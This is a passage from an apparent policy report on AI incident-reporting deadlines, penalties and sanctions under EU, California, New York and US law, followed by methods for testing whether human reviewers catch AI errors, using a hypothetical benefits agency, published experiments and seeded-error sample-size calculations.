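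Some companies that miss a deadline face much less than the maximum penalty. California and New York require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their penalties for not reporting apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the EU, the list of duties that carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover omits Article 73, so each country chooses its own penalty for a missed report. But the AI Office supervises some systems itself, such as those in the largest online search engines, and since the 2026 amendments it can fine their providers up to the same maximum for breaking any provision that applies to them.

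### Reporting a fault and correcting it

Article 73, the code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act set numerical deadlines only for reporting a fault to an authority. The Take It Down Act and Article 79 set numerical deadlines for correcting the fault.

The benefits agency wrongly stops payments to 50 people a month. If it took three days to fix the cause of these mistakes, about five more people would lose money in the meantime. If it took 15 days, about 25 would. But if the three or 15 days were only a deadline for reporting, the agency could meet it and continue to stop payments wrongly.

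Article 73 requires a provider that has reported an incident to investigate and take corrective action "without delay", but sets no number of days. The authority that receives the report has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the agency's wrong flags counted as a serious incident, and the provider took its full 15 days to report and the authority its full seven to act, 22 days would pass and about 37 people would lose money. If the authority then ordered a correction under Article 79, the provider could have another 15 working days, or three weeks, which would bring the total to 43 days and about 72 people. That total allows no time for the authority to evaluate the system, and Article 79 sets no limit on how long the evaluation can take.

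The two state laws deal with correction indirectly. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents, and breaking their own framework can cost them $1 million. A company that promised in its framework to fix such faults within ten days would have to do so. But it could leave the promise out, or remove it later if it published its reasons within 30 days.

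New York requires large AI developers to name their owners and contacts in a statement filed with a new state office. The office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or contains false information, which gives developers an incentive to correct it quickly. The charge covers only this paperwork, but a drafter could use the same daily charge for more serious faults.

Small faults may also never trigger a report. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the EU regime by Gomez and colleagues, who found that neither has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too minor to report. Neither requires reports of near misses. One wrongly suspended payment might not count as a serious incident, and without a rule that combines such cases, 600 a year might not either. The agency therefore needs one deadline for each wrongful suspension and another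 for a pattern of them.

### When the clock starts

The date a deadline runs from can matter as much as the number of days it allows. Suppose the agency wrongly stops a payment on 5 March. The claimant complains on 26 March, and a review confirms the mistake on 9 April. The table shows when two possible deadlines to repay the claimant would expire.

| The clock starts at | 15-day deadline expires | 3-day deadline expires |
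|---|---|---|
| Occurrence, 5 March | 20 March, after 15 days without money | 8 March, after 3 days |
| Discovery, 26 March | 10 April, after 36 days | 29 March, after 24 days |
| Confirmation, 9 April | 24 April, after 50 days | 12 April, after 38 days |

A 15-day deadline from discovery would return the claimant's money two days sooner than a three-day deadline from confirmation. A drafter who wants faster repayment should therefore consider when the period starts before arguing over how long it lasts.

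Counting the deadlines from when the mistake occurs protects claimants most, but the agency would miss both deadlines before it knew about the mistake. That may be acceptable if the only penalty is paying the claimant interest. It would be unfair to discipline the Head for missing them.

If the deadline instead runs from confirmation, the agency can delay it by investigating slowly, because it decides when to finish its own review. Article 73 partly avoids this by using two limits. The provider must report immediately once it establishes that the AI caused the incident, or probably did, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, so an unfinished investigation doesn't justify reporting late. The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft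 on 26 September, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

Counting from discovery is a reasonable compromise, but people may disagree about what discovery means. Under SB 53, a company could argue that it discovered an incident only when its lawyers decided that the event met the legal definition. That argument is harder to make under New York's wording, because the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough facts to support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Two checkers could still disagree about what was reasonable, but they would be judging dated documents rather than the company's account of when it decided.

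The Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline has the clearest start, because the person in the image sends a request. In *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC suggests that platforms give each request a confirmation number and send updates on its progress. Both sides then have evidence of when the 48 hours began. But the deadline can't start until the person finds the image. Benefit claimants are better placed, since they will usually notice that their money has stopped, but they may not know that the agency was wrong.

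Any deadline that starts when an organisation learns of a mistake also rewards it for not looking. If the agency never re-examined its decisions, it would discover fewer mistakes and have fewer deadlines to meet. Its regular sample of flags prevents this, as long as the requirement also sets a deadline for caseworkers to finish examining the sample.

### Enforcement so far

The FTC has been able to act against platforms under the Take It Down Act only since May 2026. Shortly before that date, CyberScoop reported, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to companies to explain how the agency would enforce the law. The FTC later warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn ordinary photographs into sexual images and which appeared to have no process for removal requests. In September it was asking people to report platforms that had not responded within 48 hours (FTC, *How to report a platform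 that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It does not appear to have brought a civil case against a platform by then.

In September 2026, a US court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, describes this as the first sentencing under the Act. The sentence came under the criminal part of the Act, which punishes the people who publish such images, so it provides no evidence about whether platforms meet the 48-hour deadline.

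Outsiders cannot yet tell how well SB 53 is working, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027. In the EU, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

### How large a penalty has to be

Economists often assume that an organisation that cares only about money will break a rule if its gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. With a 5% chance of detection, a $1 million fine costs an average of $50,000, so it deters only violations that gain the organisation up to that amount. At the same chance of detection, deterring a developer that could save $2 million by staying silent would take a fine of at least $40 million.

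California and New York both set much smaller maximum fines than their lawmakers had first proposed. California lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million before the bill passed, according to the California State Assembly, and the final law sets it at $1 million. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* lists New York's original maximums as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. If the chance of detection is 5%, a $10 million fine outweighs a gain of up to $500,000 from breaking the law, but a $1 million fine outweighs a gain of only up to $50,000. New York City's fines for skipping a bias audit are even smaller.

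The EU's percentage-based fines rise with the size of the company. A provider with €10 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of €300 million for breaking a duty on the AI Act's main list. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected fine would be €15 million, enough to outweigh any smaller gain from the breach. The AI Office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that it ignores an order. A company that turns over €10 million a day could pay €500,000 for each day of delay. By then the AI Office already knows about the breach, so a low chance of detection no longer reduces the expected penalty.

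The total penalty also depends on how the law counts violations. The FTC's maximum of $53,088 is smaller than the others, but it applies to each violation. If each ignored request counts as one, a platform that ignored 1,000 valid requests could owe about $53 million. At a 5% chance of detection, the average penalty would be about $2,650 per ignored request, which is probably far more than it costs to remove an image. The chance of detection is probably higher than 5%, because the person who made the request can see whether the image is still online.

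The sum leaves out other reasons to comply. A well-known company may fear bad publicity more than a fine, and many organisations obey the law without calculating whether it is profitable. The sum also assumes that the chance of detection is the same in all circumstances. The legal scholar Richard Craswell showed that simply raising the penalty to make up for low detection works only if this is true. If regulators catch most large breaches but few small ones, a penalty high enough to deter the small ones will be excessive for the large ones.

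The economist Steven Shavell and others have also pointed out that liability beyond an organisation's assets adds no deterrence, because the organisation cannot pay more than it has. A start-up with $5 million in assets will treat a $10 million fine and a $100 million fine as the same threat.

Drafters can raise the chance of detection instead of the penalty. Raising it from 5% to 50% increases the expected penalty tenfold, without a fine large enough to bankrupt anyone. If the agency's staff keep confirming every wrong flag, its sample of 600 flags a quarter is practically certain to reveal this, so even a modest penalty could be enough to deter it.

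### Penalties in contracts

The agency's supplier is a private company, so their contract is one place to put a penalty. Courts may refuse to enforce a contractual penalty they consider excessive. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models how large such a penalty can be when the contract promises human oversight of AI.

Bauer starts from the problem that a client cannot see from an AI's output whether anyone is able to catch its errors. A supplier can make its promise credible by agreeing to pay a set sum if the work fails. This sum has to meet three conditions:

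- It must cover the client's loss on average, even though the client can prove only some failures.
- The supplier must be able to pay it.
- Courts must be willing to enforce it.

The first condition works like the deterrence sum. If the client can prove a failure only half the time, the payment must be at least twice the loss. Proof is harder when the tool that does the work and the tool that checks it run on the same AI model, because both may make the same mistakes. For example, if this lowered the chance of proof from 80% to 50%, the minimum payment would rise from 1.25 to 2 times the loss.

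The third condition creates a loop. Since 2015, English courts have rejected a penalty clause only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that keeping people able to step in for an AI could be such an interest. But clients will pay for this ability only if contracts can guarantee it, and contracts can guarantee it only if courts enforce large enough penalties. The loop can settle with courts enforcing large penalties and a market for real oversight, or with courts enforcing only compensation and no such market. In Bauer's figures for England, the dividing line between these outcomes is an expected payment of 1.77 times the loss. For the United States and Austria, the model predicts that courts will enforce only compensation.

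The model's central logic holds up, since a computer has checked the proofs that the loop has a resting point and that a collapse into the lower resting point can be hard to reverse. This check does not cover the formulas behind the dividing lines, and no proof can show that judges behave as the model assumes. Bauer chose the main figures from legal sources instead of estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised the interest on which the model depends. Bauer also discloses running a compliance firm. The model has little bearing on fines under the AI Act or SB 53, because lawmakers, unlike the parties to a contract, can set the maximum fine. A drafter should not use 1.77 as a safe limit for a contract either.

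Bauer calculates that the harm from strict courts is at most the cost of redrafting the contract to make the payment part of the main bargain rather than a penalty for breaking it. The agency could therefore make part of the supplier's fee payable only when the supplier has completed the corrections that the Head requested. If the corrections are late, the agency keeps the money and has no penalty clause to defend in court.

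### Fines and other sanctions

A fine is only one possible sanction. The comparison below is based on how each sanction works, because the AI laws are too new to provide much evidence of their effects.

| Sanction | Who bears the cost | Does it stop the harm? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | The organisation, or taxpayers if it is a public body | Only if it leads to a correction | Paying may be cheaper than complying |
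| Suspending the AI | The organisation and people who depend on the service | Yes, for as long as it lasts | The organisation may have no alternative |
| Loss of contract | The supplier, and the buyer while it switches | Only when a better system replaces the old one | There may be no other supplier |
| Personal liability | A manager or member of staff | Only if that person can correct the fault | People may refuse the job or hide mistakes |

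Fines suit companies better than public bodies. A fine on the benefits agency would move public money from one part of the government to another, and could leave less for the staff who check claims. The AI Act lets each EU country decide how far to fine its own public bodies. It allows fines on the EU's own institutions, but caps them at €750,000 for most breaches.

Suspension fits the agency's problem more closely, because it stops the AI from harming anyone else. It is also directly tied to a missed deadline, since Article 79 requires the authority to restrict a system or remove it from the market if the provider does not correct it in time. For a company that sells only one AI product, this could be worse than any fine. But an agency that has forgotten how to work without its AI will probably plead for more time, and a regulator may feel obliged to agree. The threat of suspension is believable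 because the drafter has already required the agency's caseworkers to practice working without the AI every year.

Holding back part of the fee is easier than ending the contract and puts pressure on the supplier much earlier. Ending the contract takes longer because the agency would have to find and test another system, and it might keep using the faulty one in the meantime.

Personal liability can deter people who would not care about a fine on their employer. It makes sense for someone who deliberately harms others or falsifies records. It is poorly suited to a Head of Claims Review who misses a deadline because the agency has too few caseworkers. The people who set the budget would face no penalty, and good candidates might avoid the job.

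The AI Office can also accept a company's promise to correct a fault and make that promise binding. This may fix the fault sooner than a long dispute over a fine would. A company that breaks the promise can be fined. The AI Office must publish its decisions and name the companies involved, so even a small fine can damage a company's reputation.

### Concealment and defensive reporting

Harsh penalties can make organisations hide their mistakes, because an organisation that reports a fault often faces a penalty for it. Suppose that penalty is $100,000 and an unreported fault has a 5% chance of being detected. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the total penalty for being caught is more than $2 million, which requires a penalty of more than $1.9 million for failing to report. Doubling only the penalty for the original fault would increase the incentive to hide it.

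SB 53 could give developers an incentive not to report incidents. If a developer reports an incident that shows it broke its own safety framework, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the broken framework. If it stays silent and the state finds out, it could face $2 million, for breaking the framework and for failing to report. But if the chance of detection is 5%, the expected penalty for staying silent is only $100,000.

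Lawmakers can respond by setting lower penalties for organisations that report their own faults. Under the AI Act, authorities setting a fine should consider whether the organisation reported the breach itself, how well it cooperated, and what it did to reduce the harm. The discount helps only if it makes reporting a fault cheaper than hiding it. In the $100,000 example, with an extra $1 million penalty for staying silent, hiding would cost $55,000 on average, so the penalty after reporting would have to be lower than that.

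Waiving the penalty entirely would make reporting even more attractive, but organisations might then take less care to avoid faults. A sensible compromise is to waive the fine for an honest mistake but keep the duty to repair the damage. Governments can also make it more likely that someone else will reveal the fault. California has a channel for employees to report to its attorney general, and both states let members of the public report incidents.

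Secrecy is another way to encourage reporting. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, which makes filing one less embarrassing. But it also prevents people outside the government from checking whether officials responded well.

The opposite danger is that organisations report every trivial event to protect themselves. This could make serious reports harder to spot, especially if an authority has only seven days to act on each one, as under Article 73. Clear definitions of an incident help, as does letting organisations send a short first report and add to it later. California and New York both accept amended reports.

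Deadlines for corrections can cause a similar overreaction. If a platform risks a $53,088 penalty for leaving an intimate image online but no penalty under the same Act for deleting a lawful one, it has a reason to delete whatever people report. Limiting both kinds of error addresses this. The benefits agency's standard already does so, which means staff cannot protect themselves by rejecting everything.

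### The benefits agency's full requirement

For a single suspension, one deadline should cover both the review and the repayment, so that the agency cannot gain time by investigating slowly. Three days would be too short to ask a claimant for missing documents, so the drafter allows ten. If 200 of the 1,000 people whose payments stop each month asked for a review, and each review took an hour, the agency would need more than one full-time reviewer.

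The wider pattern needs a faster check than the quarterly standard. Suppose staff stop catching wrong flags on the first day of a quarter. Even if caseworkers finished the sample a week after the quarter ended and the Head had 15 days to respond, 112 days would pass and about 187 people would wrongly lose money. The drafter therefore splits the 600 flags into three monthly batches of 200, each with about ten wrong flags, and adds an emergency limit. If staff reject fewer than half the wrong flags in a batch, the Head has three days to stop suspensions. The process would then take about 40 days, and 67 people would wrongly lose money. A false alarm is unlikely, because staff who normally catch 80% of wrong flags would catch fewer than five out of ten less than 1% of the time.

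The sanctions compensate claimants directly and make the agency and the supplier bear the cost of delay, but they do not fine the agency. The first two numbered parts below summarize the clauses on correction and evidence, which contain the details.

> Each month, two experienced caseworkers independently re-examine 200 flags, drawn at random from all flags, without seeing the first decision. A third caseworker settles any disagreement, and they must finish within seven days of the end of the month. Over each quarter, staff must have rejected at least 80% of the flags that these caseworkers judge wrong, and no more than 5% of those they judge correct. The Head of Claims Review must correct, without further approval, every wrongful suspension that follows a flag and every failure to meet the quarterly standard. The supplier must correct the AI when the Head instructs it to. A claimant may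 require a review and appeal to the benefits tribunal, and the ombudsman may require the Head to correct a failure to meet the standard. The agency must record each flag and everything that follows from it as it happens, and link the entries. The claimant receives the reasons for a suspension and may obtain the rest of their own record. The Head and the ombudsman may read every record, and the public receives quarterly figures. The Head must decide whether a suspension was wrongful, and repay the claimant if it was, within ten days of receiving a request for review or any other information that gives reason to think it was wrongful. If the Head misses this deadline, the agency must resume payments the next day and continue them until the Head decides. If the suspension was wrongful, the agency must also pay the claimant an extra 2% of the sum owed for each day of delay. If staff rejected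 fewer than half the wrong flags in a monthly batch, the Head must stop all suspensions based on flags within three days of the result. After a failed quarter, the Head must publish the measures chosen to meet the standard within 15 days of the result. After two failed quarters in a row, or if the Head misses the three-day or 15-day deadline, the minister must order the agency to stop suspending payments on the basis of flags. After any stop, suspensions may resume only when staff meet the standard in a trial on 600 flags in which no payments stop. The last 20% of the supplier's quarterly fee becomes payable only when the supplier has made every correction due that quarter. Staff face disciplinary action for hiding mistakes or falsifying records, but not for their own honest mistakes if they report them promptly.

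The new sanctions need the same kind of legal support as the earlier clauses. The extra payment to claimants belongs in the benefits regulations, the minister's duty in a statute, and the supplier's fee in the supply contract.

On current figures, the agency would fail its first monthly check because staff would have caught none of the roughly ten wrong flags in the batch. The result would be ready by the seventh day of the next month, and the Head would have until the tenth to stop suspensions based on flags. The ten or so claimants the caseworkers had identified would each be due their money within ten days of the finding in their case. Anyone with access to the records could check whether the Head had met both deadlines.

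## Testing whether human oversight works in use

The ten or so wrong flags in the benefits agency's monthly sample can show that staff as a group have stopped catching errors. But if four reviewers share the work equally, each handles only two or three of them, so the agency can't tell whether one reviewer is careful while another confirms every flag. The sample also comes too late to check a new reviewer, or a new version of the AI, before anyone loses money. For both purposes, the agency needs a test with errors it has planted.

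### What Article 14 asks for

The main legal requirement for such oversight in Europe is Article 14 of the EU AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces it in full. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples of evidence below are for the benefits agency.

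| What overseers must be able to do | Evidence on paper | Evidence from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Training certificates | Reviewers report it when the AI starts to misread a new type of payslip |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | A warning in the training slides | Reviewers judge a claim the same way with and without the AI's flag |
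| Interpret the output correctly | A manual | Reviewers can identify which condition of entitlement the AI doubts |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A "reject" button | Reviewers reject wrong flags |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A written procedure | In a drill, staff switch off the AI and payments continue |

Article 14 concerns what a system enables people to do, so a provider could probably satisfy it with good training material and a working button, even if the agency's staff never pressed the button. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to measure what share of errors overseers catch, or sets a minimum. Before the Act passed, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argued that it should require tests of human oversight.

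The most precise part of Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Assessors could easily agree on whether both confirmations were given, but both people might have approved the match without examining it.

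European standards are supposed to supply more detail. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, systems that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the Act, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. In October 2026 the Commission announced the listing of a quality management standard, according to Ingenieros.es's *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The human oversight standard is further behind. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and took comments until 7 October.

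DIN's table of contents for the standard lists clauses on reaction times, overloaded overseers, overriding an output and "Testing for automation bias". The testing clause shares a page with the clauses before and after it, so it probably has little room for sample sizes or pass marks. DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI on the market or into service. A public body that buys its AI will probably still have to write its own test.

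The drafting process may leave weaknesses in the standards for a while. To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the formal vote on a draft if the public enquiry goes well, and to deal with comments in the next version. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that postponing the Act's high-risk duties left those on human oversight unchanged.

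### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues expect compliance tests to fall between two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether the overseer has had adequate training and knows about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick, but an organisation could tick every item without anyone catching an error. The list could also grow indefinitely, since an auditor could ask about the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

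In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while the experimenter records whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override the right decisions. Experiments can also compare arrangements, such as two ways of explaining the AI's output. Langer and colleagues warn that these experiments require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that reaching a reliable conclusion often takes several studies.

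Much of that cost comes from finding out why oversight fails and which design would improve it. Testing whether particular reviewers reach a fixed pass mark is much cheaper, because it takes only a set of prepared cases and a count of how many the reviewers judge correctly.

One solution Langer and colleagues suggest is to start with a checklist and add an experiment if the results are unclear. This would not help the benefits agency, whose checklist results would be clear because its staff are trained, the button works, and somebody reviews every flag. The agency would do better to test behaviour routinely and use the checklist to look for causes when staff fail the tests.

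Both approaches need a definition of "effective", and nobody has agreed on one. Langer and colleagues give several reasons. Fairness has multiple definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once, so people may disagree about which outputs are errors. It is hard to measure whether someone "remains aware" of a bias. The overseer's task also varies. Someone overseeing a self-driving car needs to stay alert for long periods, while someone checking hiring decisions may need training in ethics. Without a concrete standard, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible, and a small business may not know whether it complies.

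Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three ways of achieving this, each more demanding than the last:

- Handover: a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits.
- Error detection: a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
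- Synergy: a person overrides the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, ideally until person and AI together do better than either would alone.

This helps a drafter decide what to measure but does not include a pass mark. The benefits agency's 80% standard for wrong flags covers error detection, and its 5% limit for correct flags partly covers synergy.

### Approving decisions and watching over them

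A test also has to fit the overseer's role. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes between a person who acts as a "gate" and one who acts as a "switch". The process cannot produce a decision without the gate's contribution, for example when a computer acts only if a person approves. A switch can prevent or change the result of a process that otherwise runs by itself, for example when a computer acts unless a person vetoes the decision within a set time.

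At the benefits agency, a payment stops only when a reviewer confirms the flag, so the reviewer is a gate. If all four reviewers were ill for a day, no payments would stop. If the AI instead stopped payments at 18:00 unless a reviewer objected, the reviewers would be switches, and every flagged claimant would lose money on a day when all four were ill.

Baum and Laux argue that human oversight under Article 14 requires a "switch", someone who is prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene so as to substantially reduce its risks. A reviewer who must click "approve" but never thinks about the decision is only a "gate", a working part of the process. The same person can be both, but they then oversee a process they help to run, which makes it harder to stay critical. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer who looks for patterns across many decisions, or showing reviewers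 where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The agency can take both measures for its caseworkers.

Whether a reviewer is a gate or a switch matters little to claimants if the reviewer reliably rejects wrong flags, but it changes what the tester has to measure. With a gate, the person must approve each output, so the tester can count how many wrong outputs the person approves. With a switch, outputs take effect unless the person intervenes, so the tester also has to measure whether the person notices a fault without a prompt, and how quickly. The self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States in 2018 had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine. A tester who checked only that the car had an alert and a human operator would have missed that the alert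 could come too late.

When a system acts too fast for anyone to intervene, people can still set limits on it in advance, such as how sensitive its emergency brakes should be. Baum and Laux count this as a form of corrective control if people can revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves. For such systems, the test must cover the limits, since there is no human reaction to measure. Planted errors cannot fix oversight if the overseers are unable to follow the AI's work.

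### What experiments have found

The simplest way to measure automation bias is to give people advice that the experimenter knows is wrong. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

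Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, found a different problem in a much larger experiment on hiring and lending, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. Each also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back.

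The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI ignored both. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic AI. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

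The professionals did not follow either AI closely. When the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they still chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the advice. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

Even so, the advice affected who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against both women and Italians. Their own preferences had about as much influence with AI as without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to follow an AI's advice, rather than automation bias.

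The researchers had warned everyone who used the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This warning resembles the awareness described in Article 14, yet these professionals followed their AI as often as the other professionals followed the fair AI. The experiment cannot show whether the warning had any effect, because everyone who used the generic AI received it. The result does suggest that showing staff a slide about bias is poor evidence that they will resist that bias.

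How people choose between strangers in a laboratory, for a few euros, may not predict what staff do at work. The study also measured patterns of discrimination across many choices, not how many individual errors people caught. But in follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described problems that a benefits reviewer might recognise. They said they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and rarely learned whether their decisions had been right.

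The wider evidence is also discouraging. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the hiring and lending study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) lists the belief that automation does not influence human judgement among the "flawed assumptions" it identifies. But direct evidence is still limited in some fields. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies of hiring have compared the fairness of decisions by people, by AI and by the two together.

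An organisation therefore cannot assume from published research what share of AI errors its own staff will catch. The benefits agency's reviewers, who confirm everything, look more like the radiologists. If managers told them to distrust the AI, the reviewers might start rejecting correct flags along with wrong ones.

### A test with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known fault that a tester places among real cases to see whether the overseer catches it. Airports have long done this by adding images of fictional weapons to X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. The benefits agency could run its own test as follows:

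1. Collect past flags that were certainly wrong, such as those behind suspensions that the tribunal overturned.
2. Copy the facts into files for invented claimants, so that no real person's payment can stop.
3. Keep the mix realistic. If misread income causes 40% of known wrong flags, it should cause about 40% of the seeded ones.
4. Have someone outside the review team add the files to each reviewer's ordinary work, at random times over several weeks.
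5. Count an error as caught only if the reviewer rejects the flag in time to prevent a suspension and records a reason that identifies the mistake.
6. Afterwards, show reviewers the errors they missed.

The fifth step keeps reviewers from getting credit for lucky rejections. The sixth gives them the feedback that the professionals in the hiring and lending study lacked. The agency must also exclude the invented claims from its published figures and its monthly sample.

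The drafter wants each reviewer to catch at least 90% of seeded errors, although the agency's standard for real errors is 80%. Seeded errors all come from known types and are probably easier to spot, so the higher threshold leaves some margin. Testing each reviewer separately also matters. If three reviewers caught 95% of errors and the fourth caught 40%, the team would average 81% and meet the agency's standard, but claimants whose files went to the fourth reviewer would have much less protection.

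### How many errors to seed

A reviewer who catches exactly 90% of wrong flags has a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance of catching two in a row, and a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching *n* in a row. For a perfect score to show with 95% confidence that a reviewer catches at least 90%, the test needs enough wrong flags that this borderline reviewer would catch them all no more than 5% of the time. That takes 29, because the chance is 5.2% with 28 and 4.7% with 29. A reviewer whose true rate is below 90% would therefore miss one or more of the 29 at least 95% of the time.

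If the tester allows one miss, the test needs more errors, because the borderline reviewer has more ways to pass. The reviewer could catch all *n* errors, with probability 0.9ⁿ, or miss exactly one, with probability *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. For 45 errors, these probabilities add up to 5.2%. For 46, they add up to 0.8% + 4.0% = 4.8%, so the test needs 46 errors. The same method gives 61 errors if the tester allows two misses.

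A longer test is much fairer to good reviewers:

| Seeded errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true catch rate is 90% | If it is 95% | If it is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |

A reviewer who catches 98% of errors would fail the shortest test nearly half the time, and would still fail a test containing 46 errors about one time in four. Failing shows only that the reviewer has not demonstrated a 90% catch rate, so it would be unfair to discipline someone for failing. A second check on the reviewer's decisions is a better response, because it protects claimants whether the reviewer was careless or unlucky.

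The tester also has to choose the number of errors in advance. A tester who starts with 29 errors and, if the reviewer misses one, adds 17 more and applies the rule for 46 gives the borderline reviewer two chances to pass. This raises the probability of passing to 7.2%.

These calculations assume that a reviewer has the same chance of catching each error, independently of the others. If the tester planted all 46 errors on one afternoon when the reviewer was tired, the result would show only how the reviewer performed that afternoon. Spreading the errors over three months makes the assumption more reasonable.

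### Why false alarms matter

A reviewer could catch all 46 seeded errors by rejecting every flag, so the tester also needs to count each reviewer's false alarms (correct flags the reviewer rejects). The tester can get this count from the agency's quarterly sample of 600 flags. Each reviewer will have handled about 150 of them, and about 142 of those 150 will be correct.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their willingness to say "yes", and Langer and two colleagues applied it to AI oversight in 2024. Imagine that each flag gives the reviewer an impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong flags usually make a stronger impression than correct ones, but the two overlap. The reviewer rejects any flag whose impression is above some cut-off. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between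 the peaks is the reviewer's sensitivity:

> sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of wrong flags that the reviewer rejects, the false-alarm rate is the share of correct flags that the reviewer rejects, and *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For a reviewer with 90% hits and 20% false alarms, *z*(90%) is 1.28 and *z*(20%) is −0.84, so the sensitivity is 1.28 − (−0.84), or about 2.12. A reviewer who rejected 90% of all flags at random would have the same hit rate but a sensitivity of zero.

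| Reviewer | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects flags at random | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Can tell flags apart, but rejects too readily | 90% | 20% | 2.12 |
| The same reviewer, with a stricter cut-off | 68% | 5% | 2.12 |
| Just meets the agency's standard | 80% | 5% | 2.49 |

With 1,000 flags a month, staff with 90% hits and 20% false alarms would reject 45 wrong flags and 190 correct ones. If the Head of Claims Review told them to reject fewer flags, false alarms could fall to 5%, but the third row shows that hits would also fall to 68%, below the required 80%. No cut-off satisfies both limits at a sensitivity of 2.12, so staff would need better information, more time or more training.

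Sensitivity therefore helps show why a reviewer failed. It is less suitable as the pass mark, partly because it has no finite value for a perfect score and partly because it treats the two kinds of mistake as interchangeable. The agency should keep its two separate limits.

### How often to retest

Langer and colleagues leave open how often to test, and whether a new version of the AI or a change of staff should trigger another test. Both depend on what could have changed since the last test. New reviewers have no record, so they need a test before anyone relies on their decisions. For experienced staff, one test a quarter matches the agency's standard. Seeding 46 errors for each of four reviewers would add 184 reviews a quarter to the 3,000 they already do, or about 6%.

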